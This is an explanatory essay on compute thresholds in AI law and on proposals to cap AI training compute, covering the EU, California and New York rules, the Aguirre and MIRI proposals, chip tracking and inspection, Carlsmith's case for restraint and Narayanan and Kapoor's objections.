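Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose and report serious incidents.

Compute is only a first indication. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists other criteria, such as the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data, which the Commission can use to put a smaller model in the same class. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops.

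The EU's compute count covers pre-training (the long first stage of training), fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic data, according to an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to have an older model write training data and 5 × 10^24 to train a new model on it. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts the new model over the threshold, although its training run alone would not.

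California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Including integer operations covers neural networks run in whole-number arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations would miss.

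Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have the heaviest duties. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, they must publish a safety framework, update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. The legislature acknowledges in its findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks one day and need further legislation.

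New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the act with California's SB 53 when both were still bills, and found that New York's had a threshold in dollars and California's did not.

### Two proposals for a cap

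The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes worldwide caps on compute in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would allow at most 10^27 FLOP of total compute behind any model's output, and at most 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. When he wrote, no trained system had used 10^27 FLOP.

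The speed limit applies to running a model, which a training cap does not restrict. But the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second equals the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and would be enough to run ten million copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, each writing 37 words a second. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. He would therefore also make developers liable, without proof of fault, for harm done by systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality.

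A draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the draft would ban further training of any existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

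The table compares these limits with the thresholds in law. The last column shows how long ten thousand H100s would take to reach each one at the training speed assumed earlier.

| Rule | Amount of compute | Effect of exceeding it | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| MIRI draft, existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | 7 hours |
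| MIRI draft, new models | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | 2.9 days |
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Duties | 29 days |
| California | 10^26 operations | Duties | 290 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Forbidden | 7.9 years |

The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose a low number because setting the cap too high could be catastrophic. Under their rule, inspectors would count the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the count by using less precise arithmetic.

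The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s could operate only at a site that its government had declared to inspectors. On favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, an undeclared cluster of legal size could break the 10^23 FLOP limit on retraining existing models in about 73 days.

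### From the factory to the inspector

Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, so both proposals focus on chips. Scher and colleagues describe a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced processors in them, mostly at two or three plants. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception.

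Under the draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. The United States already controls exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them, but a system for tracking individual chips worldwide exists only as a design.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Each country would have 120 days to locate its clusters and submit a register listing the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

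Governments could check the register using sales records, power data and interviews with people who build data centres. Scher and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expect sites with 10,000 H100s to be detectable and much smaller ones to be hard to find. The limit of 16 is therefore well below what anyone can confidently detect from outside.

A developer can also rent chips. At $2.95 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on rented H100s would cost about $2 million, so many ordinary companies could afford to break the treaty's main cap. To enforce the cap, a cloud company would have to verify who its customers are and add up each one's use. It would also have to share the totals with its competitors or a regulator, because a customer could split a run among several providers. Cloud companies already collect some information about what their customers run, but a count shared between companies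 would be new.

Limits built into the chips could reduce the need for trust. A chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages, and Aguirre describes several controls based on this:

- A station could time the chip's signed reply to find out roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
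- Each chip could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.
- A licence could allow a certain number of operations, after which the chip would stop until it received a new one.

Phones that lock when stolen already use similar technology, and Aguirre believes that today's AI chips have what a first version needs. Scher and colleagues are much less confident. They cite an estimate that controls that could withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. The weaker versions might be enough to hold a company to a national law, since it has a lot to lose if it gets caught, but a treaty between rival states needs the stronger ones.

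Until those exist, people would have to inspect the sites. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, on site. They could also watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

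No such inspectorate exists for AI, but there are precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But legitimate uses of AI computing, such as answering customers' questions, are more common than legitimate uses of uranium enrichment, and an AI inspector would have to distinguish forbidden from permitted work on the same machines.

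Inspection also can't stop a country that openly expels the inspectors. The draft proposes sanctions first, then other ways of disrupting the project. Carlsmith, in an essay on restraining AI development, suggests that countries might build approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that each could trust the others not to break out of the agreement. A compute cap between great powers may therefore depend on a threat of force, which itself creates a risk of war.

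### Running models and scattered chips

The MIRI draft would restrict the making of new models and leave people mostly free to run old ones. Running an old model could also be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues argue that the world should stop before it has trained one that is. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. But AI systems took on far more of the laboratories' research during 2026, so a treaty signed now would probably have to limit what existing models may work on. Scher and colleagues warn that compliance with such limits is much harder to check than training and might become impossible to check.

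A cap on computing speed like Aguirre's would help with one enormous system, but it would do less about many systems that each stayed under the limit, unless regulators could show that the systems were working together.

Small sites pose a similar problem for training. A hundred undeclared clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they could exchange data fast enough. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together or if their connections exceed 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. It also bans research on training methods that would work over slower links. The cluster rule makes scattered training illegal but doesn't help anyone detect it, so preventing it depends heavily on the research ban, sales records and whistleblowers.

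Lowering the limit to eight chips would make scattered training harder but would burden more people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that almost no hobbyists could afford 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. But a university or small company would exceed the limit with just three standard servers of eight H100s each. It might then have to move the chips to a declared data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Military data centres would also need inspection, though the draft allows less intrusive methods there.

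The burden would also grow if chips kept improving. If their speed doubled every two years, one chip would reach the limit after eight years. To prevent this, the draft would ban the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

### Restricting research

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so someone has to keep lowering it or stop the improvement. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

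Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, Transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of average progress. The draft treaty's technical director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days either the United States or China could veto the change.

The draft therefore also restricts research on decentralised training, better AI chips, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The treaty body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, and countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal. To enforce the rules, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this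 is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the drawbacks would be considerable. Governments would follow the careers of people who had broken no law. The world would lose the money and electricity that better chips and algorithms would save. The restrictions might also be unconstitutional in the United States. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it.

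The line between permitted and forbidden work would also be hard to draw. A better method for training medical models may also improve chatbots, and AI safety research often requires experiments on capable models.

Checking a rival's research is harder still. A country may be able to confirm that another has built no new data centres, but a secret team of researchers needs little more than an office and some hidden chips. Carlsmith compares this with the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years while bound by it. He expects the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research to be much more frightening than any needed to track chips.

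### Who would control the cap

The draft's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could block any decision. Other countries would give up the right to build advanced AI, while these two states would keep some control over whether anyone could build it.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative concentrates power more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with between one and ten people. Aguirre makes a similar case in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, and adds that publicly owned AI and payments to the people whose data trains it could spread the benefits. As a technical safeguard, he suggests that a chip's licence should need signatures from several governing bodies, so that no single body could switch off everyone else's machines.

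Carlsmith gives a reason to worry less about control within one country. An AI regulator could approve models without owning them, just as an aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any. This would be harder between rival countries. An international body would need to examine an American model's most valuable secrets to judge whether the model is safe, and the United States would assume that China would soon have them. The rivals might then share everything, merge their projects, or let one of them dominate and set the rules. Carlsmith regards the resulting concentration of power as one of the main dangers of restraint.

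### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith still thinks the world should try hard to be able to slow AI development down. He works at Anthropic but gives his own views, and he assumes that losing control of advanced AI is a realistic danger. If, in some realistic futures, humanity survives only by taking more time over safety, it needs a way to take that time.

A common objection is that no country will slow down because each gains by racing, whatever its rivals do. Carlsmith answers with an invented example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes.

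Let V be the value that the country puts on surviving in a world it leads, and W the value it puts on surviving in a world that neither side dominates, with extinction worth nothing. If the rival is waiting, rushing is better only when

0.5 × V > 0.9 × W, or V > 1.8 × W.

A country that values leadership less than that should wait if it expects its rival to wait, but should usually rush if it expects its rival to rush. Both racing and restraint can therefore be stable. The numbers are only illustrative, and the argument fails for a leader who does not believe in the danger. But it shows that distrust between rivals does not by itself make a race inevitable.

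Governments can restrict compute because the chip supply is concentrated, but algorithmic progress limits how long a restriction will work. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute would catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, but he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

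During any delay, people die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and other catastrophes remain possible. Carlsmith uses rough annual figures of 0.75% for an individual's risk of death and 0.1% for the risk of some other existential catastrophe. He estimates from these that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a year's delay could easily do this at first but is less likely to later. This supports a pause that people keep reviewing, but gives little support to one that lasts until someone proves AI safe.

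### The case against control

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including export controls on chips and licences to build models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and that costs keep falling. They add that criminals would ignore the licences and that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep control.

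MIRI's team agrees that the barrier is falling and would restrict research for that reason. It disagrees more with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether money is enough. A state with $10 billion can't buy advanced chips if the few companies that make them are forbidden to sell to it, so the price of training matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest while the supply chain stays concentrated. Their argument becomes much stronger if China or anyone else builds a second supply chain.

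They also think even successful controls would do harm. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as the many computers running Windows in the 2000s were vulnerable to the same worms. Employees of only a few companies would have the access that deep safety research requires. If someone leaked or stole a model, a society that had relied on restricting access to it would have weak defences.

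Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection is that it is illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They regard estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as personal judgements with no solid basis. Scher and colleagues base much of their case on such an estimate, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But the risk could still be large even if the estimate is unfounded, and a government that waits for agreement may get it only after a disaster.

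Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, which includes early warning systems, better defences and wide access to AI for defenders. Scher and colleagues answer that attackers may have an advantage until the defences are ready, and that some weapons may be too cheap and effective to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor also support several measures whatever AI turns out to be, including transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California's threshold triggers similar duties, so their case against caps and licences is compatible with a law like California's.
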